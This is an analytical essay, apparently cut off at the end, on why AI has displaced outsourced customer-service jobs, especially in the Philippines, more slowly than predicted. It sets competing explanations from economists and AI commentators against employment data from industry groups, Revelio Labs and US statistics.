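# Why AI replaces workers more slowly than its abilities suggest: evidence from outsourced customer service

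## How outsourced customer service works and where AI enters it

In outsourced customer service, one company pays another to answer its customers, often from a country with lower wages. Software built on large language models can now hold a fluent conversation and look up an account. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named customer support as the clearest example of a job category that would be "totally, totally gone", according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Yet contact centres in the Philippines, the largest offshore location for this work, added about 60,000 workers that year, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

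### One contact, from menu to specialist

Suppose a phone company bills a customer $40 for roaming during a week spent at home. The customer calls and reaches a recorded menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response. The menu needs only the caller's number and a key press or spoken word indicating that the call is about billing. It can give the account balance or due date, but it isn't authorized to change anything, so the call goes to a person.

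That person is a first-line representative, who may well work for an outsourcing firm. The representative has to confirm that the caller is the account holder, and then needs the itemised bill, the terms of the plan and the phone company's roaming rules. This requires access to the customer record and the billing system, mostly to read them and leave a note. The representative has limited authority, which might be to give a goodwill credit of up to $25. The disputed charge is above that limit, and the bill doesn't show why a foreign network reported the phone, so the representative passes the case to a higher level.

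The specialist who takes over the case may well work for the phone company. The specialist can open network logs that the first-line representative could not, and these show that the phone connected to a mast across a nearby border. The specialist also has the authority to cancel the whole charge and the system access to correct the bill and block roaming on the line. The contact counts as a resolution, meaning that the problem is solved and no further contact is needed, only if next month's bill is right.

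Customer service on Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, is a real example of a similar setup. A rule-based chatbot first sorted each request by type (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Requests it could not settle went to workers, who followed decision trees with set replies and recommended actions for common situations. The average chat in the study lasted under eight minutes. In 43% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, so the end of a chat doesn't reliably show that the problem was solved.

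Language models are best suited to the conversational part of this work. But the outcome of the roaming dispute also depended on what the person answering could see and had permission to do. A fluent model with the first-line representative's access and the same $25 limit would also have had to hand the case over.

### Clients, providers and the move offshore

In the example, the phone company is the client, and the outsourcing firm it pays is the provider. Providers can be very large. Concentrix, an American provider, reported in its annual *Form 10-K* for the year to November 2025 that it had about 455,000 staff in 74 countries and more than 2,000 clients, including seven of the ten largest US banks. Its 30 largest clients have stayed for an average of 16 years. The company handles large volumes of its clients' customer data and lists misconduct by its own staff as a risk, which gives a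 client some reason to limit the provider's access and authority.

Cost is the main reason to outsource. The broadest survey of the trade, *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007), is old but still useful on the industry's structure. It covered almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries, though not the Philippines. Labour made up about 70% of a centre's costs in the richer countries, and outsourcing providers paid workers 18% less than centres that companies ran for themselves. Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2006) found that outsourced and offshore centres focused on controlling costs, while in-house centres typically focused on service quality and gave representatives more room to solve problems. A provider can also cover more languages and time zones than most clients could alone, and can add or shed staff as the number of contacts changes. Clients have traditionally paid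 by the hour, but AI is now unsettling that arrangement, according to *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (Ammachchi, 2026).

Offshore work is only one part of customer service. In the 2007 survey, companies ran two-thirds of the centres themselves, although outsourcing providers' centres were larger and employed 56% of the workers. Most centres (86%) served customers in their own country or region. A rise in Philippine employment can therefore reflect work moved from elsewhere.

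The move abroad sped up in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the cost of sending data over long distances fell sharply. India took the early lead because it had many English-speaking graduates who were willing to do the work. More than 60% of the Indian centres that Holman and colleagues surveyed recruited mainly people with college degrees, a share that few European countries came near. Managers at the Indian centres reported sales growth of 89% a year.

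The Philippines overtook India in outsourced customer service about 15 years ago, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Its graduates generally speak an American style of English and know American culture well, and a 1995 law introduced tax incentives for foreign investors. Price doesn't seem to explain the switch, since by 2012 a strong peso had made the Philippines more expensive than India. In eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?*, Sharath Narayana attributes the switch partly to concerns about Indian accents. Narayana co-founded Sanas, which sells accent-changing software, and so has an interest in saying this, but the explanation fits the prices, since clients seem to have paid somewhat more for conversations that went better.

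Philippine wages remained far below American ones. Representatives in the Philippines earn from 15,000 to over 120,000 pesos a month, or about $243 to $1,948, while the US average is about $2,866, which Rogelberg takes from the job site Indeed. The American average is nearly twelve times the bottom of the Philippine range and about one and a half times the top. These figures don't directly show how much a client saves, because they compare a range with an average and leave out offices, managers and the provider's margin. But they suggest that AI that takes over a representative's work in the Philippines saves much less in wages than it would in the United States.

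### Staff turnover and hidden job losses

Representatives change jobs often. The typical centre in the 2007 survey lost 20% of its staff a year, counting promotions, retirements and dismissals as well as resignations. The average was 25% at providers and 19% in-house, and in India turnover reached 40%. Working conditions explain a good deal of this. Turnover was 36% where representatives had little discretion and supervisors monitored them closely, and 9% where they had wide discretion and little monitoring. More recent data from one employer also suggest short tenures. The workers in Wang and colleagues' study, who did the job as remote gig work in 2024, had been there for 12.5 months on average.

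Turnover is expensive. Holman and colleagues estimated that replacing one representative cost about two months' pay, or three to four months' pay including lost productivity. New representatives received about 15 days of initial training and then took two to four months to become proficient, depending on the type of economy. These costs make software that doesn't need replacing every year or two appealing to managers.

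High turnover also lets a centre shrink without dismissing anyone, which economists call shrinking by attrition. A centre with 1,000 representatives and a turnover of 25% has to hire 250 people a year to keep its size. If AI takes over a tenth of the work, the centre can hire 150 instead, and a year later it has 100 fewer people. Layoff counts don't include these losses, and the people who lose most are those who would have applied for the missing vacancies. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide headcount is now 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At a turnover of 20%, a complete stop to hiring would reduce headcount by that much in a little over three months.

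Growth in total employment can also hide job losses. In his Straits Times article, the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some positions while they expand others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The net figure of 60,000 new Philippine jobs doesn't measure either effect.

### Menus, AI assistants and AI agents

Automation in customer service is older than language models. By 2007, about 40% of the centres that served the general public used phone menus like the one in the roaming example, compared with 25% of those that served businesses. Scripted chatbots, such as Taobao's rule-based one, do the same job in text. Both match a request to a category, then give a fixed answer or route the customer onward, and they fail when the request fits no category. These tools already handle many of the easiest requests. Concentrix reports that the calls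 and chats still reaching its staff have become more complex and take longer because simple requests have moved to self-service. The requests left for newer systems are therefore harder, on average, than customer requests as a whole.

An AI assistant works alongside a representative, who stays in charge of the conversation. One of Concentrix's products finds ready-to-use answers during a call, then transcribes and summarises it. It can also adjust the representative's pronunciation and suppress background noise. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that workers in Davao City, in the southern Philippines, use AI to reply faster, improve their grammar and cope with heavy workloads, but fear that it may eventually replace them. The measured gains are moderate. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which an assistant raised the number of issues resolved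 per hour by 15%, and less experienced staff benefited most. Top performers may gain less. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, gives evidence that an assistant can disrupt their routines.

An AI agent talks to the customer itself and acts in the company's systems, for example by issuing a refund. Alibaba developed one for Taobao in May 2024, using a language model to choose each next step. At the time of Wang and colleagues' experiment that August, it handled only standardised issues, which made up less than 10% of chats. That share comes from an early system, so it is weak evidence of what current models could handle. Each chat the agent handled still had a designated worker, who remained responsible for the outcome and could watch the chat on a separate screen and take it over. Monitoring software flagged chats that seemed likely to fail and triggered an escalation,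 the handover from the AI agent to a person.

The same language model can power either an assistant or an AI agent. In the roaming case, an assistant might draft the apology and propose a credit for the representative to approve, whereas an AI agent would grant the credit. Turning an assistant into an agent mainly requires giving it access and authority, and the client has to decide whether to do that.

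### Capability, substitution and diffusion lag

Capability here means what an AI system can do when it has the information and access that a task requires. Substitution means that AI does work that a paid person did or would otherwise have been hired to do. This includes jobs left unfilled because AI does the work, which matters in a trade with such high turnover. The diffusion lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a task and AI doing a large share of that task in the economy.

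A job combines many tasks, so AI can take over some of them without replacing the worker. Forecasters often infer from what AI can do that it will replace people. Rogelberg quotes an estimate by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks had high automation potential. Suppose the phone company's provider gives its first-line representatives an AI assistant that finds the roaming rules, drafts the explanation and writes up the notes. Software now does three tasks that a person used to do, but the representative still checks who is calling, decides on the credit and answers for the decision, so no single job has disappeared.

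The provider does need less labour for each contact. If the gain is the 15% that Punongbayan cites, 87 representatives can do what 100 did before. If the number of contacts stays the same, a provider with 25% annual turnover could reach 87 in about six months by not replacing those who leave. If the client sends 15% more contacts, perhaps because it has closed a centre at home, the provider still needs all 100.

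## Four explanations of why people still do this work

Suppose the phone company's provider buys an AI agent that does well in a demonstration, and a year later the provider employs no fewer people. The AI agent may have made too many mistakes. The phone company may not yet have connected it to the billing system. Representatives may cost so little, and contacts may be growing so fast, that replacing people wasn't worth the trouble. Or the provider may have stopped hiring for this client while adding staff for another, so the change doesn't show in its total headcount. Economists, computer scientists and commentators have offered versions of all four explanations for AI's effect on work in general, and some for call centres in particular. The explanations lead to different expectations about when jobs will be lost and who will lose them.

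### The models still lack something

People who expected AI to transform the economy quickly often explain its modest effects by saying that new technology takes time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thought the models weren't good enough to be worth much outside programming.

Patel's argument starts from hiring. Companies hire people all the time, even though employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones. An AI system with a human worker's abilities would be much less risky and easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies of it had learned, and the company could add more copies of a system it had already vetted. Companies should therefore adopt such a system faster than they hire people. They had not adopted AI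 that quickly by late 2025, so Patel concluded that it did not yet have those abilities. He also quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and experienced immigrants fit into a new economy at once. Byrnes expects that AI with fully general abilities could do whatever makes this possible.

Patel saw the same gap in the revenue of AI developers. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He estimated that the developers' revenue at the time was about ten thousand times too small.

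Customer service is a good industry for testing the hiring argument because contact centres have high turnover and are used to taking on new workers. They already have training courses, supervisors who monitor conversations and specialists who take the hard cases. If an AI agent could use the same screens and learn the job the same way as a new worker, a centre would have to change very little to use it.

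Patel thought the models mainly lacked continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. His *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), written six months earlier, describes more than a hundred hours he spent building language-model tools for his podcast. The tools tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped to write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A model could pick up his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. He considered written instructions a poor substitute, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

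In the roaming dispute, a representative who has handled twenty complaints from the same border town will suspect the mast before anyone checks the network logs. An AI agent that can't learn on the job will treat the twenty-first complaint like the first, unless somebody notices the pattern and adds it to the instructions. Developers could train a model for each such situation, but Patel doubts this is worthwhile, since most jobs consist of many small tasks that differ between workplaces. A large provider such as Concentrix faces this problem with each client, because each has its own products and rules.

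In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Patel underrates what companies could do with the models they have. They can give a model a curated set of good examples, store notes from earlier cases or retrain it periodically, and people are expensive to train too. A specialised system also doesn't have to handle everything, because it can learn to pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as contact centre workers already do. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks that something else holds the models back on most tasks. In programming, for example, they were often simply confused. Greenblatt adds that people are better than models at judging whether they have done something well, and learn more from each attempt.

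That judgement is hard to make in customer service because customers often come back about a problem that seemed solved, as they did on Taobao. An AI agent that learned from how each chat ended would often treat an answer as successful when it hadn't solved the problem.

Claims that AI can already do the work sometimes rest on hearsay. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Cal Newport discusses an opinion piece in which Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, wrote that someone had told him AI agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of a call centre's staff. Newport wants people to respond to what AI demonstrably does instead of what somebody believes it might do.

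If missing abilities are the main obstacle, jobs should fall soon after AI agents can resolve a given kind of contact about as dependably as representatives do. Little else would prevent the change, and centres could shrink quickly through attrition. Jobs should fall at old and new companies alike. If staffing held steady for several years after AI agents became reliable, that would be strong evidence against Patel's explanation.

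However, this argument can easily become circular, because Patel infers missing abilities from slow uptake and then uses them to explain it. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. AI developers' modest revenue persuaded him that the work required more than he had realised. It is reasonable to learn from a failed prediction in this way, but doing so allows any delay to count as evidence of a missing ability. Measuring reliability separately, on the tasks that representatives actually do, would avoid the problem. Patel's essays also describe the models of 2025, and he has since adopted a much shorter timeline.

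### Organisations change slowly

In AI as Normal Technology, an essay they restated in September 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A new capability has to go through many steps before it affects society, and many of the obstacles along the way are outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat slow uptake as evidence that models are weak. Some readers moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood the view.

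In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, developers build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. In the roaming case, a model might first become able to work out why a bill is wrong. Someone then has to build a product that can read the phone company's bills, and managers have to learn when to trust it. Finally, the company needs a rule about which charges software may cancel, and it may have to renegotiate with its provider.

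Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can make a feature available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than a year old, and use has grown since, but the distinction still applies to contact centres. Taobao deployed its early AI agent but gave it few chats, although the software's limits may explain that as well as the company's caution does.

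The historical model is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the larger gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades.

Radiology is a more recent case, and a harder one for Patel to explain. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States has risen by 10% in a decade, according to an economist Rogelberg interviewed. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. If so, an occupation can survive for years even if nobody can name what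 the software lacks. But radiologists are protected by their medical licenses and their duties beyond reading scans, and first-line representatives have no such protection.

The business professor Ethan Mollick argues in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (One Useful Thing) that adoption is slow partly because companies can have few clear written rules for how they work. He cites a study by Ruthanne Huising in which employees mapped everything their own company did and found duplicated work, semi-official ways of getting things done and entire processes whose results nobody used. Traditional automation needs clear rules, so someone has to find out how such a company really works before building a tool for each process. But Mollick suggests that companies might be able to skip this step, because developers had begun to train AI on results instead of procedures. A company might only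 have to define a good customer interaction and provide enough examples, and the AI would work out how to produce one. He leaves open whether this would work.

Mollick's point about unwritten rules and Patel's about continual learning partly describe the same problem. A new representative learns the unwritten rules by asking coworkers, and an AI agent that could do the same would not need a description of how the company works. The two explanations conflict over the obstacles that would remain. The client might still refuse to let software move money, or the provider might lose revenue by using it.

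According to a summary by Microsoft, Mollick later wrote an article for The Economist that blamed IT governance, risk-averse procedures and the impulse to fit AI into existing structures. The summary links this to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's J-curve, a pattern in which a new technology lowers performance before it pays off. Microsoft sells AI to companies, so it benefits from the view that the customer's organisation is at fault.

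In a survey, two-thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services told the World Bank that they were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen a change in their job structure (Manila Bulletin, 2025). This gap fits the explanation that organisations are slow to change, but it would also appear if the AI wasn't good enough to change anyone's job.

Comparing companies is a better test. An old bank and a new one can buy the same models. If old systems and habits are the obstacle, the new bank should employ far fewer representatives per customer, whereas both banks should still need people if the models are the obstacle. Because a new bank may offer only a simple account and therefore receive easier questions, the best comparison is how many people each bank needs for contacts of similar difficulty.

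The slow pace of change so far may not last. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a gradual start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts the case for slow diffusion with the view that highly capable systems will adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that they make better versions of themselves.

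### Cheap labour and growing demand keep people employed

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks that AI may be increasing the demand for representatives. Slok (2026) argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effect would appear first in the Philippines and India, where outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment. But unemployment in both countries has fallen since 2021, to about 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India. He concludes that AI still shows no sign of causing job losses in the most exposed economies.

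Slok's explanation is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because people found many more uses for the cheaper power. Slok wrote on his blog that the same is happening to call centre work, Rogelberg reports. When AI makes each interaction cheaper, companies serve more customers, open more channels and enter markets they would previously have ignored. In April Slok had applied the idea to professional work in general, calling it the "Jevons employment effect", according to Fortune (2026).

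For this to increase employment, the number of contacts has to grow by more than the labour per contact falls, and people have to handle the additional contacts. People are likely to handle them if AI mostly assists representatives, who then get through more work at a lower cost. If AI agents resolve contacts on their own, the number of contacts could grow tenfold without creating any jobs for representatives.

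AI could also help offshore workers without any growth in total demand. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, cites research by Brynjolfsson in which automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. She told Rogelberg that a modern version of this effect may be happening in call centres, since companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. An assistant that corrects grammar, or software that changes an accent, makes a representative in Davao City a closer replacement for one in Ohio. Jobs would then move from the United States to the Philippines.

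Low wages also help offshore workers keep their jobs, because they give a client with centres in both countries a reason to automate the American one first.

Some customers may also prefer a person, whatever the software can do. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, doubts that AI can yet deal with complex problems. Even if that changes, he expects some companies to keep offering human contact because it makes customers feel valued.

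Slok's unemployment figures only weakly support his conclusion. The Philippine contact centre and business process sector employed 1.68 million people in 2025, according to The Manila Times (2026), out of a national labour force of roughly 50 million. If one in ten of the sector's workers lost their job and didn't find another, the unemployment rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. The comparison also starts in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping unemployment high, so the recovery could easily hide a loss of that size.

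If cheap labour and growing demand keep people employed, the costly domestic jobs should go first while offshore jobs continue to grow. But companies had been moving this work abroad for more than two decades before ChatGPT, so the pattern alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. If Slok is right, people should also be handling more contacts worldwide. If Harrington is right, offshore jobs should grow fastest where AI removes a disadvantage, for example on voice calls where customers struggled to understand an agent's accent.

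If offshore and domestic jobs fell together, that would count against both explanations. This could well happen, because offshore representatives often have little authority and handle simple requests, which are the easiest for an AI agent to take over.

### Substitution has begun, and the totals hide it

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs disputes that AI has had little effect on these jobs. It reports a fall in worldwide headcount that began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

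Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compares call centre employment with other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, call centre employment stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have hurt both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference well. Changes specific to customer service could still explain it, such as better self-service apps or a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic.

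Some large employers say they want AI to reduce costs. TP, one of the largest call centre operators, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another provider, has said that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Neither figure is evidence that AI has replaced anyone yet, and the second is also a sales pitch to clients.

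The Manila Times points out that the Philippine sector can keep growing even as the entry-level work that brings people into it shrinks. That matters because the country has about 850,000 new graduates a year, and many young Filipinos find their first job in customer service. The industry replies that AI is moving its work towards higher-value services. In May 2026 the Contact Center Association of the Philippines renamed itself the Customer Xperience Association.

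*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the Philippines' revenue from service exports is still rising while growth in outsourcing employment slows. Software doing a growing share of the work could explain this, but so could higher prices or a shift towards services that earn more per worker.

Some outsourcing workers in the Philippines already consider the threat serious enough to strike over. *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that they are planning a "National Day to Disconnect" to demand fair redeployment and protection against displacement. Workers may notice unfilled vacancies on their own teams before they show up in statistics. But the protest is mainly evidence of what workers fear, and it can't be used to estimate how many jobs have gone.

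A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) illustrates how jobs can disappear without layoffs. In the simulation, AI systems apply for the same vacancies as people. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs account for about three-fifths of the lost jobs, and reduced hiring accounts for the rest. When AI costs as much as people do, firms lay nobody off, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points because people don't get jobs they would otherwise have got.

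In the simulation, expensive AI does more harm than cheap AI because cheap AI leads firms to expand, which creates work for people as well. Slok's mechanism and hidden substitution can therefore operate in the same market. How many people AI displaces in the simulation depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. The numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they can't be used to estimate the size of any effect in real contact centres.

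Some evidence on actual hiring comes from the United States. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how exposed each public company was to agent software of all kinds by measuring how closely its share price moved with weekly use of such software. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming tool that could do much more on its own than earlier ones, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job postings. This fits the idea that hiring weakens first. But the study covers the whole economy, and a programming tool is at best an indirect test of what AI does to customer service.

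If substitution has begun in contact centres, hiring should fall before layoffs appear, and headcount should drop below its earlier trend, even where it is still rising. Anyone can claim that employment would have been higher without AI, so testing the claim requires data on vacancies and on how many beginners each centre hires, along with a fair comparison group of similar office jobs. If centres gave a large share of their contacts to AI agents and kept hiring beginners at the old rate, the case for hidden substitution would be much weaker.

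### Where the explanations overlap and conflict

Several of these explanations can be true at once. AI agents might reliably reset passwords but fail at billing disputes. Old companies might be slow to use them even for password resets, and might move the work on billing disputes from Ohio to Manila. Jobs would then fall in America and rise in the Philippines, though the rise would be smaller than without AI.

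The people behind these explanations also agree on more than their tone suggests. Narayanan lists the gap between capability and reliability among the things that slow AI down, which is compatible with much of Patel's complaint. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes an argument that Patel could also accept. It argues that the tasks easiest to measure are seldom the complex ones that make up professional work, so people who rely on benchmarks overestimate AI's effect in practice.

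Patel and Narayanan disagree most clearly about what would follow if a far better model appeared tomorrow. Patel's argument implies that companies would adopt it about as readily as they hire people, or faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect a long period of reorganisation. The Carnegie Endowment's map of the AI jobs debate largely passes over this difference. It sorts people by how soon they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear. It lists brittleness and poor learning together with organisational friction as reasons for slow adoption. Grouping them is good enough for a rough forecast, but it doesn't help a contact centre manager judge whether the next model will change much.

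Slok sees no sign of job losses in the most exposed economies, but Revelio Labs sees call centres falling behind other office work in similar countries. If AI caused that decline, it began replacing workers within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the lag to explain is shorter.

These are the main questions of fact on which the explanations part:

- Can an AI agent with a representative's access and authority resolve ordinary contacts as dependably as the representative does? If it can't, Patel's explanation is enough for those contacts. If it can, and staffing stays the same for years, something else is holding companies back.
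- When a company gets a better model, does it soon give the model more contacts, or does it first have to rebuild its systems and rules?
- Do new companies need far fewer representatives than old ones for contacts of similar difficulty?
- How much does the number of contacts grow when each one becomes cheaper, and do people or AI agents handle the extra ones? Slok's argument requires a good deal of growth and a continuing role for people.
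- Do domestic jobs disappear while offshore jobs grow, or do both fall together? Growth offshore would fit Slok and Harrington, although ordinary outsourcing could also produce it.
- Do contact centres hire fewer beginners than similar office employers in the same country, and is the difference larger where AI agents take more of the contacts? That would be stronger evidence of substitution than a fall in total headcount, which could have many other causes.

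## What employment figures show, set against the predictions

Customer service employment is falling worldwide and in the United States but still rising in the Philippines. The declines are a few per cent a year, far smaller than the boldest predictions implied, so there is a lag between AI's abilities and its effect on jobs. The lag is probably shorter than one would infer from the Philippine figures alone, because AI may already be replacing some workers elsewhere. It is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused, since companies were also moving work abroad and cutting staff hired during the pandemic.

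### Slower growth in the Philippines

*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that Philippine contact centres employed 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. The figures come from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, which forecasts 1.73 million for 2026. Its president, Haidee Enriquez, said the growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement".

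The association's sector also includes accounting, human resources, content moderation and other office work for foreign clients, so not all of these people are representatives. A provider's total could rise even as it lost representatives, if it hired more accountants than it lost representatives.

The contact centres make up about 89% of a wider sector that also sells information technology services. Fortune's account of Torsten Slok's argument refers to 2 million Philippine call centre workers, but that figure seems to cover the whole sector. The Straits Times and Ayeng report that the sector's workforce grew by 3.7% in 2025, while Ammachchi gives 4.4%, a difference of about 13,000 jobs. The lower figure is better because Ayeng reports it as a result, alongside headcounts of 1.82 million for 2024 and about 1.89 million for 2025. Ammachchi was writing in July 2026 but still described 4.4%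 as the growth "expected" for 2025, so it probably comes from an earlier forecast.

The slowdown over several years matters more. The wider sector's employment grew by 8.2% in 2023, and at that rate it would have added about 150,000 people in 2025 instead of 70,000. Growth forecasts for 2026 range from 2.6% to 3.6%. Contact centre revenue rose by 6.9% in 2025, and revenue per employee rose by about 3%. Higher prices could explain the rise per employee as well as AI could.

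In July 2026 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), which represents the wider sector, cut its employment target for 2028. The association now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers, down from the 2.5 million in its 2022 roadmap. The old target was already out of reach because it assumed 2.3 million people in contact centres, which would have required employment there to grow by about 11% a year from 2025.

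In The Straits Times, J.C. Punongbayan calculates that reaching the top of the new range requires growth of roughly 4% a year, close to what the sector achieved in 2025. He therefore considers the cut partly a correction of ambitious expectations. That is fair for the top of the range, but the middle implies growth of less than 2% a year, and the bottom implies fewer jobs in 2028 than in 2025. IBPAP's forecast of a possible decline is significant because the group has good reason to be optimistic about jobs in its own industry.

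IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the revision to AI adoption, changes in buyers' behaviour and competition from other countries, according to HCAMag's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. He did not say how much each contributed. Punongbayan adds that proposed American limits on offshoring could make clients postpone expansion before any law takes effect.

Philippine totals may also miss some recent losses. Ammachchi reports that companies there rarely announce layoffs and that many put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without ending their employment. If companies still count these workers as staff, the totals will lag behind the losses.

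### A falling worldwide count

Revelio Labs' worldwide count is now 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent, and the latest shows the steepest fall. If the readings start in March 2009, they run to June 2026, so the average decline since the peak is about 2.2% a year.

Revelio gets these numbers from public online profiles in which people list their jobs, rather than from employers, and its software sorts the job titles into occupations. Because many workers have no profile, it gives each profile a weight. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* gives two examples: if 90% of American engineers have profiles, each profile counts as 1.1 people, and if 25% of German nurses have one, each counts as four.

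To set the weights, Revelio compares its profiles with official employment statistics. Detailed figures by occupation are available for the United States, and Revelio extrapolates to other countries using data from the International Labour Organization. It estimates how likely workers are to have a profile based on their occupation, makes a separate estimate based on their country, and multiplies the two. This method treats occupation and country as independent, so it assumes that customer service representatives are as over- or under-represented relative to other workers in the Philippines as in the United States.

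That assumption is doubtful for offshore work. A representative in Manila who speaks English all day for a foreign company is probably much more likely to have a profile than most Filipino workers. American representatives may not differ from other Americans in this way. If so, Revelio gives the Manila profiles too much weight and overcounts Philippine representatives. Philippine employment has been growing, so this error would make the worldwide fall look smaller than it is. Other countries could have errors in the opposite direction.

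The latest figures are also the least certain. People can be slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio estimates unreported job changes from how late people reported earlier ones. The steepest fall is in the latest figures, so it depends most on these estimates and may change as people update their profiles.

The Philippine and worldwide figures can both be right. Cavell, an analyst firm that expects demand for representatives to keep growing, estimates that there were 15.3 million worldwide in 2025. On that estimate, the Philippines has only about a ninth of them, and a worldwide decline of 2.2% a year is about 340,000 jobs. If the Philippines added 60,000 jobs, the rest of the world would have lost about 400,000.

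The two counts also cover different people and periods. Revelio sorts workers by occupation, so a new accountant at a Manila provider raises the industry's total but not Revelio's. The Philippine figures compare 2025 with 2024, and the industry has only a forecast for 2026. Revelio's figures include the first half of 2026, when the decline was steepest.

Offshoring would explain why the decline began in high-income countries, but it doesn't easily explain a worldwide fall. A job that moves from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged, unless the new centre needs fewer people. In Revelio's data, employment has also stalled or declined in middle-income countries as a group. The Philippines may be doing better than similar countries, or its growth may come from work other than answering customers. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) reports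 that India's top IT firms added only 17 employees, net of departures, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. This is only a little evidence that offshore growth isn't universal, because IT firms sell a great deal besides customer service.

Revelio finds that when call centre workers in middle-income countries change jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

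### Falling employment in the United States

The United States has much more detailed figures. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the total number of customer service representatives for its ten-year projections. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives the latest total, and its projections for 2024 to 2034 give the previous one. The BLS also surveys employers, and the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports those results. FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has two more series. *Employed full time* comes from a survey of households, and *All Employees, Business Support Services* covers an industry that includes outsourced call centres.

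| Source | Coverage | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections, Bureau of Labor Statistics | All representatives, including the self-employed | 2,814,000 in 2024; 2,666,000 in 2025 | −5.3% |
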